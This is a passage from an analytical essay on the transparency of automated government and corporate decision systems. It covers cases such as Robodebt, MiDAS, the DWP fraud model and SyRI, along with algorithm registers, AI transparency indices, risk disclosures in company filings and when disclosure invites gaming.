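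The Royal Commission's preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), points to the savings target as the reason for the silence, describing how far public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". Vendor secrets don't explain it, and neither does the risk of cheating, since knowing that the department averaged annual income would not have helped anyone hide earnings. Governments do have a good reason to keep legal advice confidential, because officials who expect publication may stop asking awkward questions, but that justifies withholding it from newspapers, not from Cabinet or the Ombudsman.

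### MiDAS

Michigan made a similar mistake but imposed harsher penalties. In late 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which private contractors had helped to build. Employers report wages quarterly and claimants report theirs weekly, so MiDAS spread each quarter's wages evenly over its weeks and looked for claimants who had reported less. It sent them a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If they didn't answer within ten days, it recorded fraud, and the state could demand the money back plus a penalty of four times the amount.

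By mid-2015 MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state reviewed some of these cases and that 93% of those reviewed had been wrongly flagged.

The agency had stopped letting the computer decide alone in August 2015. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives figures for a separate group of about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. The agency had reviewed 14,454 of them by then and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%. In 72% of those reversals, the original decision had rested on averaged quarterly wages. Involving people made the accusations more accurate, but nearly half of those reviewed were still wrong, perhaps because staff were looking at the same averages.

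Michigan's officials seem to have hidden less from their overseers than Australia's did, but they told the accused too little. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the state's Auditor General found the agency needed to explain its fraud accusations more clearly. Someone told only that she committed fraud can't know that the software assumed she earned the same amount in each of thirteen weeks. She therefore can't point this out to the agency, which loses its easiest way to learn about its own errors. The state had refunded about $21 million by 2017, and in 2022 it agreed to a $20 million settlement with people it had falsely accused.

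### The UK's fraud models

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a better reason for secrecy. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. Soon after the department began accepting these requests online, fraudsters exploited them. In 18 months it received about 100,000 suspect claims, worth between £98 million and £147 million, according to Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

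Since 2021 a machine-learning model has estimated the probability that each request is fraudulent, based on how staff dealt with past requests. DWP employees review the high-scoring requests and decide whether to pay them. They also review some low-scoring requests, without knowing which are which, so that they do not treat a referral as evidence of fraud.

Outsiders learned very little about the Department for Work and Pensions' automated systems by asking. Public Law Project complains in *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* that the department had refused many freedom-of-information requests about them. The National Audit Office, which audits government accounts, was the first to confirm, in July 2022, that the department used machine learning against Universal Credit fraud. The government declined to publish the results of its trials, saying fraudsters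 could use them, in a written answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*.

The Public Law Project, a legal charity, eventually obtained an 11-page analysis of whether the model treated groups of claimants differently. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Computing's *AI bias uncovered in UK welfare system* reported that the department had blacked out important details, including which age groups were most affected. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee also pressed for answers, and the department promised to publish its analysis of bias.

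DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares each age group with claimants aged 35 to 44, and foreign nationals with UK nationals.

| Claimants | Likelihood that the model refers them | Likelihood that staff then refuse the advance |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 times | 0.86 times |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Foreign nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |

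The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but staff refused far fewer of the older group's referrals. Referrals of foreign nationals were about as likely to end in refusal as anyone else's, but the model referred foreign nationals more than twice as often, so they were also more than twice as likely to go through a check that cleared them. DWP admitted that the model was working less well than it expected for some groups and promised to retrain it. DWP also counts every refusal as a correct referral, so its figures cannot show which honest claimants staff refused by mistake.

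Both the harm and the gains look small, the harm by comparison with Robodebt or MiDAS. People whom staff cleared typically waited one extra day for their money. DWP's most senior official, Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by flagging about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. He credited the department's other controls with preventing much larger losses. The department has not published what the model costs, so outsiders cannot tell whether it saves more than it costs.

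Publishing the age groups also weakened the department's earlier case for secrecy. If knowing that the model picks out older claimants helps fraudsters, they now have that information, and the department evidently accepts the risk.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has had more success keeping other information secret. In April 2022 Jake Hurfurt, a researcher at the campaign group Big Brother Watch, asked for its assessments of the risks its models posed to people's data. DWP refused, then released redacted copies, according to Local Government Lawyer. Hurfurt appealed, and judges read the withheld material in private. The First-tier Tribunal dismissed his appeal in 2026 in *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor*. The Information Commissioner's Office had also let the department withhold details of its models in a decision on another request, *Department for Work and Pensions*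 (2024), under an exemption for information whose release could hamper crime prevention, although it criticised the department for releasing some of the information late.

These decisions carry weight because the people who examined the argument had no stake in the fraud figures. But the decisions concern particular documents, and the department now applies the same exemption widely. In its entry in the UK's public register of algorithms, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP withholds 17 fields on this ground. A list of the model's inputs might help a fraudster, but it is harder to see how he would benefit from knowing how often the department uses the model or what data-sharing agreements it has. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* adds that the department has withheld even the names of programming languages, and now refuses to release some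 kinds of information it used to disclose.

Cost can also block disclosure. Solicitors Journal's *Lotz v Information Commissioner* describes a 2026 case about the algorithm that decided when to move people from older benefits to Universal Credit. The tribunal found that the department held more information than it had admitted, but that finding it would exceed the legal limit on the cost of answering a request. An agency therefore has to disclose less if its records are poorly organized.

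DWP has shown more to a watchdog than any freedom-of-information request has obtained. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, was checking whether the model discriminated against them, and DWP let IMA staff see classified data on a visit. According to IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), this satisfied them that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. But a model can refer more foreign nationals without using nationality, if other facts about their claims differ, and claimants have to take the watchdog's word that nationality is not a factor.

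### A court that would not take the government's word

The Netherlands ran a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), which combined personal data from different parts of government to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. When civil society groups sued, the government refused to tell the court in any useful detail how the system drew its conclusions. In February 2020 the Hague District Court struck down the legislation behind SyRI because it violated the right to respect for private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*).

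The Dutch court that ruled on the SyRI fraud detection system accepted fraud detection as a pressing social need, but found no fair balance between that need and the intrusion into people's lives, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*. IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* reports that the court's main objections were that the system was too opaque, gathered too much data and had purposes that were too vague. Neither the risk model nor its indicators were public, so the court could not establish how sophisticated the system was. Human Rights Watch (2020) reports that the authorities did not persuade the court that they had to hide how the model calculated risk. It also points out that without this information, people under suspicion could hardly challenge the decision to investigate them.

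The tribunal in Hurfurt's case and the Dutch court heard much the same argument about fraudsters but had different questions to decide. The tribunal had to decide whether certain documents were exempt from disclosure, and if they were, the department could keep using its model as before. The Dutch court had to decide whether the state could justify using SyRI at all, which the state struggled to do because it would not explain how the system worked. Secrecy therefore did the British department little harm, but it helped lose the Dutch government its system. The Dutch plaintiffs did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone, which they could hardly have done without seeing how it worked.

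### Public registers

A register requires an agency to describe its systems before anyone asks. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which dates from November 2021, is a form on which public bodies state what an algorithm does, how it affects decisions and what data it uses. Few public bodies filled it in during the first three years. Trendall found that only nine of the 125 records online in April 2026 dated from before 2025, although an audit office survey in autumn 2023 had found that 32 of 87 government bodies were already using AI. The government then made records compulsory for central departments and many of the bodies attached to them. By a later count in Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, 73 bodies had published 136 records.

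It is unclear whether 136 is nearly all of them or a small fraction. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, reports that the government met its target of publishing a record for every relevant tool it had identified in its departments by March 2025. That target excluded the departments' associated bodies and relied on the government's own list of tools. DWP has 12 of the records. Counsel describes other tools at the department, including one that gives every housing benefit recipient a risk score and several that it was testing, but adds that the full extent of its automation is not public. Outsiders therefore have no independent list to compare with the 12 records.

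The register also has no enforcement mechanism. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets departments leave out information that might harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game a process. These exemptions resemble those in freedom-of-information law, but a person who thinks a department has misused them has nowhere to complain. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that departments risked "marking their own homework". The requirement to publish records rests on government guidance and is not yet law.

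American federal agencies publish far more entries. A 2020 statute and a White House memorandum require most of them to list their uses of AI every year. The 2025 inventory, released in April 2026, contains 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The previous year's had 1,757. Only 1,818 of the 2025 entries were in use or being tested.

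The total depends as much on how agencies report their AI as on how much they use. NASA went from about 18 entries to 425, FedScoop reported, which accounts for more than a fifth of the whole increase. Asked whether agencies were using more AI or reporting it better, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution said it was "probably both and also NASA". The Justice Department acknowledges that its list is incomplete because it has withheld some information, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish theirs.

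For people like those MiDAS accused, the content of the entries matters more than their number. Agencies label 445 of the American systems "high-impact", which requires the agencies to test them and offer people a way to appeal. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally, counts only 16 with a stated appeal process. Many agencies left the question blank, so the true number may be higher, but a claimant reading those entries would not learn how to appeal.

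Neither register would have been certain to catch the two worst failures. The American inventory covers only federal agencies, and MiDAS belonged to a state. Robodebt's rule was simple division, which the American definition of AI would probably leave out. The British standard does cover simple algorithms, and an honest record of Robodebt would have had to mention averaging, which Cabinet's paper omitted. Australia has required agencies to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many are hard to locate or contain little useful information.

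### Elections, auditors and courts

Outsiders did learn the most important facts in each case, but late, and rarely because the agency chose to tell them.

| System | What outsiders needed to know | In use from | When they learned it | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Averaging had no legal basis | 2015 | 2019, and in full in 2023 | Court action, then a Royal Commission |
| MiDAS | Most fraud findings were wrong | 2013 | 2016 | A state review, after press reports and an audit |
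| UK advances model | Which groups it flagged too often | 2021 | 2025 | Freedom-of-information requests and a parliamentary committee |

Elections helped most in Australia, where the party that won power in May 2022 had promised a Royal Commission. A new government gains from exposing its predecessor's mistakes. New managers at a company sometimes gain in the same way, but shareholders don't have to consider replacing managers every three years. Elections also give the government in office a reason to keep quiet about its mistakes until the vote. And they help only with scandals large enough to become an election issue, which an extra day's wait for an advance will never be.

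Unlike journalists investigating an insurer, auditors have a legal right to look inside an agency, and the National Audit Office used that right to reveal a model that a UK department would not discuss. But no one is obliged to act on an auditor's findings. Michigan's auditor criticised the state's unemployment agency in January 2017. That audit was at least the fifth critical one since 2011, according to the Associated Press (2017). Overseers can also be misled when they rely on officials to hand over the right papers, as Australia's Ombudsman was.

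Courts can hold an agency to constitutional and human rights, as the cases in Houston and The Hague showed. Citizens can also use freedom-of-information laws to demand an agency's documents without suing it, but those laws don't cover insurers. The Public Law Project's 11 pages were redacted, but an outsider could not have obtained even that much about an insurer's fraud model by request.

Public agencies thus have stronger legal reasons than firms to explain themselves, but the people who run them have weaker personal reasons to do so. When Australia settled with Robodebt's victims, taxpayers paid. The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared four of the six people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, the minister in 2015 and later Prime Minister. It found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct but did not refer them for prosecution, because criminal courts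 could not hear their key admissions. Its report appeared 11 years after Cabinet approved the scheme, so an official who wanted to meet a savings target in 2015 had little reason to fear such a report.

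## When does it pay a firm to be understood?

An official who explains a mistake usually gains nothing, but a company can profit from letting the right people inspect its operation. Many large American employers pay their staff's medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. Suppose the invented insurer's agents do this work for a supermarket chain. If the agents pay a bill twice, the chain loses the money, so before signing it asks how often they overpay and insists on sending in its own auditors. The insurer agrees because otherwise a rival would get the contract.

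The insurer's interest in reducing overpayments is close to society's. The chain pays for the overpayments and also pays the insurer, so it will pay the insurer more, or stay longer, if there are fewer of them. The chain's auditors can check the insurer's figures against the bills, and the chain can leave when the contract ends.

A wrongful refusal by the same agents saves the chain money. The patient who loses that money can't threaten to end a contract with the insurer, because she has none. The auditors can see the logs but have little reason to count refusals unless enough staff complain. Although the agents are following their instructions in both cases, the insurer will explain the other kind of error but not a wrongful refusal.

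| Who bears the harm | Harm | Do they pay or fund the owner? | Can they check? | Can they leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer that funds its own health plan | Bills paid twice | Yes | Yes, by audit | Yes, when the contract ends |
| Bank that rents a fraud detector | Fraud that the detector misses | Yes | Yes, from its own losses | Yes |
| Shareholder | Lower profits | Yes | Partly, from audited accounts | Yes, by selling |
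| Patient in the employer's plan | Wrongful refusals | Only indirectly | Rarely | Only by changing jobs or plans |
| Benefit claimant | A false debt | No | Rarely | No |

### Why owners pay for audits

Many companies hired outside auditors before any law required it. Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained why in *Theory of the Firm* (1976).

Suppose a man owns all of a company worth 100. He could spend 10 of its money on a grander office, which he would enjoy as much as 7 in cash. He doesn't, because all 10 would be his own money. If he then sells half the shares, the office would cost him only 5, since the new shareholders would bear the other 5, so he buys it.

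The buyers expect this, so they value the company at 90 and pay 45 for their half. The founder ends up with 45 in cash, shares worth 45 and an office worth 7 to him, or 97 in total. If he could convince the buyers that he would not spend company money on the office, he would have 100. An audit that costs the company 1 and makes such spending impossible to hide would leave him with 99, so he will ask for the audit himself, and would do so at any price up to 3.

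Jensen and Meckling called these losses agency costs. They include what investors spend on watching the manager, what the manager spends on reassuring them, and whatever waste remains. Buyers of shares subtract the expected costs from the price, so the founder pays for them all and wants them as low as possible. Lenders charge a higher interest rate for the same reason. The manager therefore agrees in advance to produce accounts and have an outsider verify them.

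The same reasoning applies to an AI-run operation that needs outside money. A lender whose AI agents approve loans will borrow more easily if an independent expert has confirmed that the agents can tell good borrowers from bad ones. But this reasoning covers only harm to the people who provide the money. If the agents also turn away creditworthy applicants from one part of town, investors lose a little profit and the applicants lose much more. If a health insurer's agents refuse valid claims and few patients appeal, investors gain, and buyers who foresee this will pay more for the shares. An audit designed to reassure investors therefore need not count those refusals.

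Jensen and Meckling also assume that buyers estimate the waste correctly. Unraveling depends on the same assumption, which is more plausible for a bank considering a large loan than for an employer choosing a health plan.

### Underwriters and regulated lenders

A company that sells liability insurance to the owner of an AI-run operation has a reason to find out how it works, because the insurer pays if the owner is held liable for injuries the AI agents cause. The insurer can require test results before it offers cover and lower the premium for owners with good ones. Kierans and colleagues' evidence from nuclear security, where good records made cover easier to get, suggests that insurers reward documentation.

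An underwriter, however, cares only about the harm its client would have to pay for, so insurance can pass on the pressure that liability creates but adds little of its own. In the earlier example of the defective claims model, the insurer expected to pay only 0.6 million if it did not test. An underwriter that took over this risk could offer a discount of at most 0.6 million for testing, well short of the 2.2 million that testing and repairs would cost on average, so the insurer still wouldn't test. If the law made the insurer pay for all the harm, the underwriter would expect to pay 6 million and could offer a discount large enough to cover the cost.

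Lenders have to explain some of their decisions whether or not it pays. American law requires a lender that refuses someone credit to give the main reasons. This can help the lender slightly, since an applicant who discovers an error in her credit record may correct it and reapply. The requirement also affects companies that sell credit-scoring models. A bank that rents a model needs reasons it can put in its letters, so a vendor whose model cannot supply them may lose the sale, even though the vendor itself has no duty to the applicant.

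Each letter still goes to one person, who learns that her debts were too high for her income, but not that the lender refused most people on her street. To see that, someone would have to collect many letters or get access to the lender's records, as a bank supervisor can.

### Companies that sell models to businesses

If paying customers can make a company explain itself, AI developers that sell to businesses would be expected to disclose more than those that sell to the public. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks and can afford experts to read the documentation.

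*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available test. It scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Developers could earn one point on each of 100 questions about how they built their flagship model, what it can do, and how people use it. Two researchers independently scored every answer and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could contest their scores.

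| Main customers | Scores out of 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Amazon 39 | 68 |
| Businesses and consumers | Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, xAI 14 | 30 |
| Consumers | Meta 31, Midjourney 14 | 22.5 |

Wan and colleagues suggest that the large gap arises because business buyers ask for assurances about training data and risks. IBM advertises its models on these grounds. But the sample contains only four companies that sell mainly to businesses, and one of them, Amazon, scored no better than Google. All four also wrote their own reports for the index, and companies that did so scored about twice as high on average as companies whose information the researchers had to find in public sources. Self-reporting cannot fully explain the gap, though, since Google, OpenAI and Meta also wrote their own reports and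 averaged less than 36.

The leading companies may also have had less to lose by disclosing. IBM estimated that its model cost $10 million in total, and Writer estimated $7 million to $8 million for its own. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models thought to have used the most computing power. IBM's openness could reflect how little it had to lose as well as how demanding its customers were.

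The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41, which Stanford University (2025) reported as 40. Much of the fall may be due to changes in the test. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and the researchers deliberately made some of the others stricter. They also added four companies, none of which scored above 32.

Some companies became more secretive, though. In 2024 OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but in 2025 it did not, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it had used. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared yet.

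Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* concludes that companies' transparency scores depend mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than on industry-wide incentives. It bases this on the range of scores. On each main topic about how companies build their models, at least one company scored zero and another scored 90% or more. If industry-wide pressure made openness impossible, IBM could not have earned every point for data, computing power and other inputs.

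That range rules out a single incentive that affects every company equally, but incentives could still differ between companies, and Wan and colleagues describe several. Developers facing copyright lawsuits have a reason to hide their training data, and developers that report their models' risks may help people sue them. The five big companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranked fourth to eighth out of 13. The researchers suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. With only 13 companies, incentives are hard to separate from company choice, and IBM's managers may simply have chosen what their customers would pay for.

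An index can influence a company's choices more easily than it can change its incentives. In response to being ranked, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 questions each for the 2024 edition, and AI21 Labs raised its score from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. But half as many companies submitted reports in 2025 as in 2024, and one that declined argued that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a company that sells to businesses.

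An insurer could run its claims agents on IBM's model and publish nothing about them. A patient could learn a good deal from IBM's 95 points about how IBM trained the model, but nothing about the instructions the insurer gave it.

### What business customers see and others do not

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers products closer to the insurer's. It records 45 pieces of information on each of 30 widely used AI agents, based on public documents and corrections from the companies. Eight of the items concern safety, such as safeguards, test results and known incidents. Of the 240 safety entries, 135 were blank because the researchers found no public information.

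The researchers found no information for 66% of the safety entries on business agents, which companies use to automate their work, compared with 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat assistants. The pattern for model developers is the reverse.

The business products did offer some kinds of assurance. Of the 30 agents, 25 had at least one documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2, under which an accountant examines how a company protects its customers' data. Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms define safety mainly as compliance and data security, which cover the risks that fall on the customer. Companies usually give the full SOC 2 report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential, so everyone else learns only that the company has passed.

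HubSpot, which sells software for marketing and customer service, is typical. It lists its certifications and reports that an outside firm tried to break into its agent product, but it has not published the method or results. A large customer could perhaps obtain them before signing. The researchers counted only public information, so they could not tell how much business customers learn in private. Only four companies gave them substantive comments on their entries. Information missing from an entry may therefore exist without being public.

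If the insurer bought such a product, it might know a great deal about the security of its patients' records, but the patients might not even know that they were dealing with an AI agent. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Business platforms generally leave disclosure to the companies that use them, which have their own reasons for saying little.

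The websites that agents visit are outsiders too, and they can refuse entry. Being recognisable therefore helps an agent if websites want its business and hurts it if they would rather keep agents out. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs each request it sends so that websites can confirm where it came from. Six of the 30 agents instead identify themselves the way an ordinary Chrome browser does. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent.

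### Which harms companies report to investors

Securities law is one test of whether companies explain the harms that can hurt their funders. Companies listed in the United States must describe their material risks, those a reasonable investor would consider important, in public filings, and they can be held liable for misleading statements. Some economists argue that this is enough to cover harm to other people, because that harm eventually leads to fines, lawsuits or lost sales for the company.

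Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, checked whether it does. They used three public databases to compile 9,001 incidents between 2016 and September 2026 in which an AI system contributed to harm. They identified the companies that had supplied or used each system and collected 18,229 filings from 328 of them. An AI model then sorted the incidents and the risks described in the filings into the same 24 types, such as discrimination, security weaknesses and false information.

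For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had company filings from before and after the incident, and they checked whether those filings had named that type of risk. For example, when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, the incident counted as disclosed because filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned of harmful content. Changes to Google's search algorithms also cut the traffic of independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, and no Alphabet filing mentioned that type of risk.

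For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company never named that type of risk in its filings. Companies named the type for 67% of system failures, which include errors, security weaknesses and unreliable behaviour, but for only 2% of "social system harms", such as disinformation, damage to the news media and growing concentration of power.

To check the AI model's work, a person independently labelled 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings, and agreed closely with the model on both. Two AI models then reread a sample of 94 matched incidents, and each concluded that for 89 of them the filing described the kind of harm that had occurred.

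Companies that disclose more types of risk will match more incidents by luck. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year. By chance alone, 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms would have fallen under a type the company had already disclosed. The actual figures were 62% and 1%. The gap persisted among the 13 companies that had both kinds of incident, so it is not merely because careful companies happened to cause system failures.

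The 2% figure depends heavily on how finely the researchers divided the risks.

| How closely a filing had to match the incident | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type, out of 24 | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| Same broad area, out of seven | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any harm from AI | 26% | 20% | 33% |

Counting disclosures by seven areas is far too generous, because a warning about inaccurate chatbots then counts as disclosing damage to the news media. Counting by the 24 types is more sensible, but the safest conclusion is that filings omit harms to society more often than system failures, by a margin that depends on the method.

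A company can name a type of risk without revealing much. In one match, the relevant sentence in Microsoft's filing was "AI algorithms may be flawed." Nearly half of the valid matches in the sample rested on a general statement like this. A patient reading such a statement in an insurer's filing would learn that its AI might make mistakes, but not how many it had made. After an incident whose type they had already disclosed, companies usually left the passage unchanged or revised it without adding anything about the risk. They reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves.

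Even these general warnings mostly described harm to the company. Of the 383 disclosed incidents involving failures or limitations of AI systems, 245 were described in passages that named nobody else as harmed. Investors may reward such warnings. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Tianqi Jiang and others that found share prices reacted less to an AI incident when the company had disclosed the risk beforehand, although investors may have already known about the risks companies chose to mention.

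The researchers think filings omit social harms because these harms fall on the public at large, so individuals rarely have a claim against the company. But only 63 of the 169 social harms fell on society as a whole, and the filings left out nearly all of the rest too. The Turkish news sites, for example, were identifiable businesses that lost income. So having identifiable victims may not be enough to get a harm disclosed unless those victims can also make the company pay.

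The study could not test that directly, because it did not measure what any incident cost. A risk missing from a company's filings may have cost it nothing, or the company may have failed to disclose a cost. Company size also matters. Amazon had already named the risk type in its filings for only eight of its 150 incidents, and Apple for 12 of its 72, perhaps because no single AI failure would concern an investor in so large a company.

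Disclosure of AI risks has grown quickly. The share of incidents whose risk type the filings never named fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, although disclosure of social harms hardly improved. Of the 972 times a company began to disclose a type of risk, only 6% came within a year of a similar incident of its own, and 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. The growth seems to reflect public discussion of AI more than what each company had learned about its own systems.

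When companies had only used someone else's AI system, as the insurer did, their filings had already named the risk type for just 24% of incidents, compared with 58% when they had supplied the system. The study also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which had more recorded incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Most of the incidents come from news reports, so the study also misses harms that journalists never discovered, probably including wrongful refusals that nobody appeals.

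### The promises of September 2026

Some AI companies have recently promised to let in outsiders who are neither customers nor investors. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

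On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it. He said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

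Embedded evaluators could solve the problem of checking, because they would see records that no customer sees. The public's gain depends on who chooses the questions and who can publish the answers. OpenAI kept much of the control over both when it let investigators in after the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor who reports only to a company's board would be more like the one in Jensen and Meckling's theory, who protects the company's investors.

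The public cannot leave if a company breaks either promise. The company risks embarrassment, and perhaps stricter laws, but it does not lose a contract. The record of earlier promises to the White House is mixed. Wan and colleagues cite research on 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration, among other things, to protect their models from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 had published nothing about how they were keeping that promise. When the index's researchers asked a partly different group of 13 companies about the same subject in 2025, eight disclosed their security measures, some for the first time.

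## Can outsiders know too much?

In the hypothetical insurer example, publication left society 6 million better off because outsiders used the document to find faults and compare insurers. Other people could use the same document to cheat, raise prices or break into the insurer's systems. If they did more than 6 million in harm, the insurer would be right not to publish, whatever its motive.

### Cheating

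When agencies refuse to explain their fraud models, they usually say that claimants would use the explanation to cheat. Cofone and Strandburg argue that a disclosure seriously increases such gaming only under four conditions:

1. The decision rests on a loose proxy, a stand-in that often differs from what the decision-maker really wants to measure.
2. The disclosure concerns traits that people can change.
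3. The change costs people less than they gain from it.
4. The change makes people look more eligible without making them so.

One example is a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it asks for ten hours of volunteering, almost anyone can qualify, so the test is both easy to game and inaccurate. If it asks for ten hours a week over five years, few people will do that just to get the job. Rules that are easy to game are therefore usually inaccurate. A rare exception is when police know a gang's secret meeting place, which lets them identify its members very accurately until the gang finds out and moves.

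The insurer could apply the four conditions to each thing it might publish.

| What the insurer might publish | Loose proxy? | Can patients change the trait? | Cheaply? | Without meriting payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents pay bills under 300 unchecked | Yes | Yes, by splitting a bill | Yes | Yes |
| Certain phrases in a doctor's note avoid a review | Yes | Yes, with the doctor's help | Yes | Yes |
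| Back surgery requires six months of physiotherapy first | Partly | Yes | No | No, they then meet the condition |
| The fraud score rises with age | Yes | No | No | Does not arise |

Only the first two rows meet all four conditions. The insurer could keep those two rules secret and publish the others, along with its error rates, which patients can't change by rewording a claim. Secrecy would not fully protect the two weak rules. Cofone and Strandburg cite research on Uber drivers, who worked together in online forums to exploit the company's algorithm until Uber closed the loopholes.

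Honest patients can use the phrases too. If the insurer wrongly refused a claim because of the doctor's wording, a patient who has the wording changed is correcting an error. Suppose 100 refusals depend on wording. If 70 of those claims were valid, publishing the phrases would mostly correct mistakes, but if only five were valid, it would mostly help cheats. The insurer's errors therefore help show whether fear of gaming is a good reason for secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg suspect a self-serving motive when a company already grants many undeserved claims but still cites gaming as its reason for not explaining its decisions.

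They concede that keeping a moderately accurate rule secret is sometimes best, when a better rule would cost too much. They also warn that people with more money may be better at gaming the rules. A hospital's billing department would learn which phrases help a claim sooner than a patient filling in her own form, so the insurer should show such rules only to an overseer.

### Prices that rivals can see

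In 1993 Denmark's competition authority wanted concrete suppliers to compete harder. The suppliers posted list prices but gave individual customers secret discounts, which averaged at least a quarter of the list price. The authority began collecting the prices customers actually paid at 18 production sites and publishing them under each firm's name, with a delay of about three months. It hoped that builders would shop around.

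Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, report that prices for the two grades of concrete whose prices were published rose by an average of 19% between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose 1.9%. Around Aarhus, most of the increase came between April and July, just after the first figures appeared. Prices there had varied by up to 30% around the average, but by late 1995 they varied by 2% to 4%, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

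A secret discount is profitable because it wins a customer before rivals can respond. If rivals can read about the discount and match it, the supplier loses income and gains little, so it stops offering discounts.

Albaek and colleagues considered other explanations for the price rise. Construction was recovering, but suppliers had plenty of spare capacity. Even in 1987, when output was more than 50% higher, they had used only about 41% of their capacity. Wages and energy prices barely moved, and cement became cheaper. The study's main weakness is that it has no prices from before publication began or from regions where the authority published nothing. The authority stopped publishing in December 1996, after noting that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because they had risen.

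Publication had a different effect on German petrol stations. Since September 2013 they have had to report every price change immediately to a central database that supplies phone apps. Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2023), in *Whom to Inform about Prices?*, compared German stations with French ones and found that the rule cut petrol prices by about 2.7% and diesel prices by about 1.8%. The big oil companies already made their stations check local rivals' prices several times a day, so sellers learned little from the database. Drivers learned much more, especially petrol drivers, who drive less than diesel drivers and had been less well informed. Horvath, in *Germany's Market Transparency Unit for Fuels*, also found that stations' margins fell by one or two cents a litre. Some estimates over a longer period show prices rising instead, so the German result is not settled.

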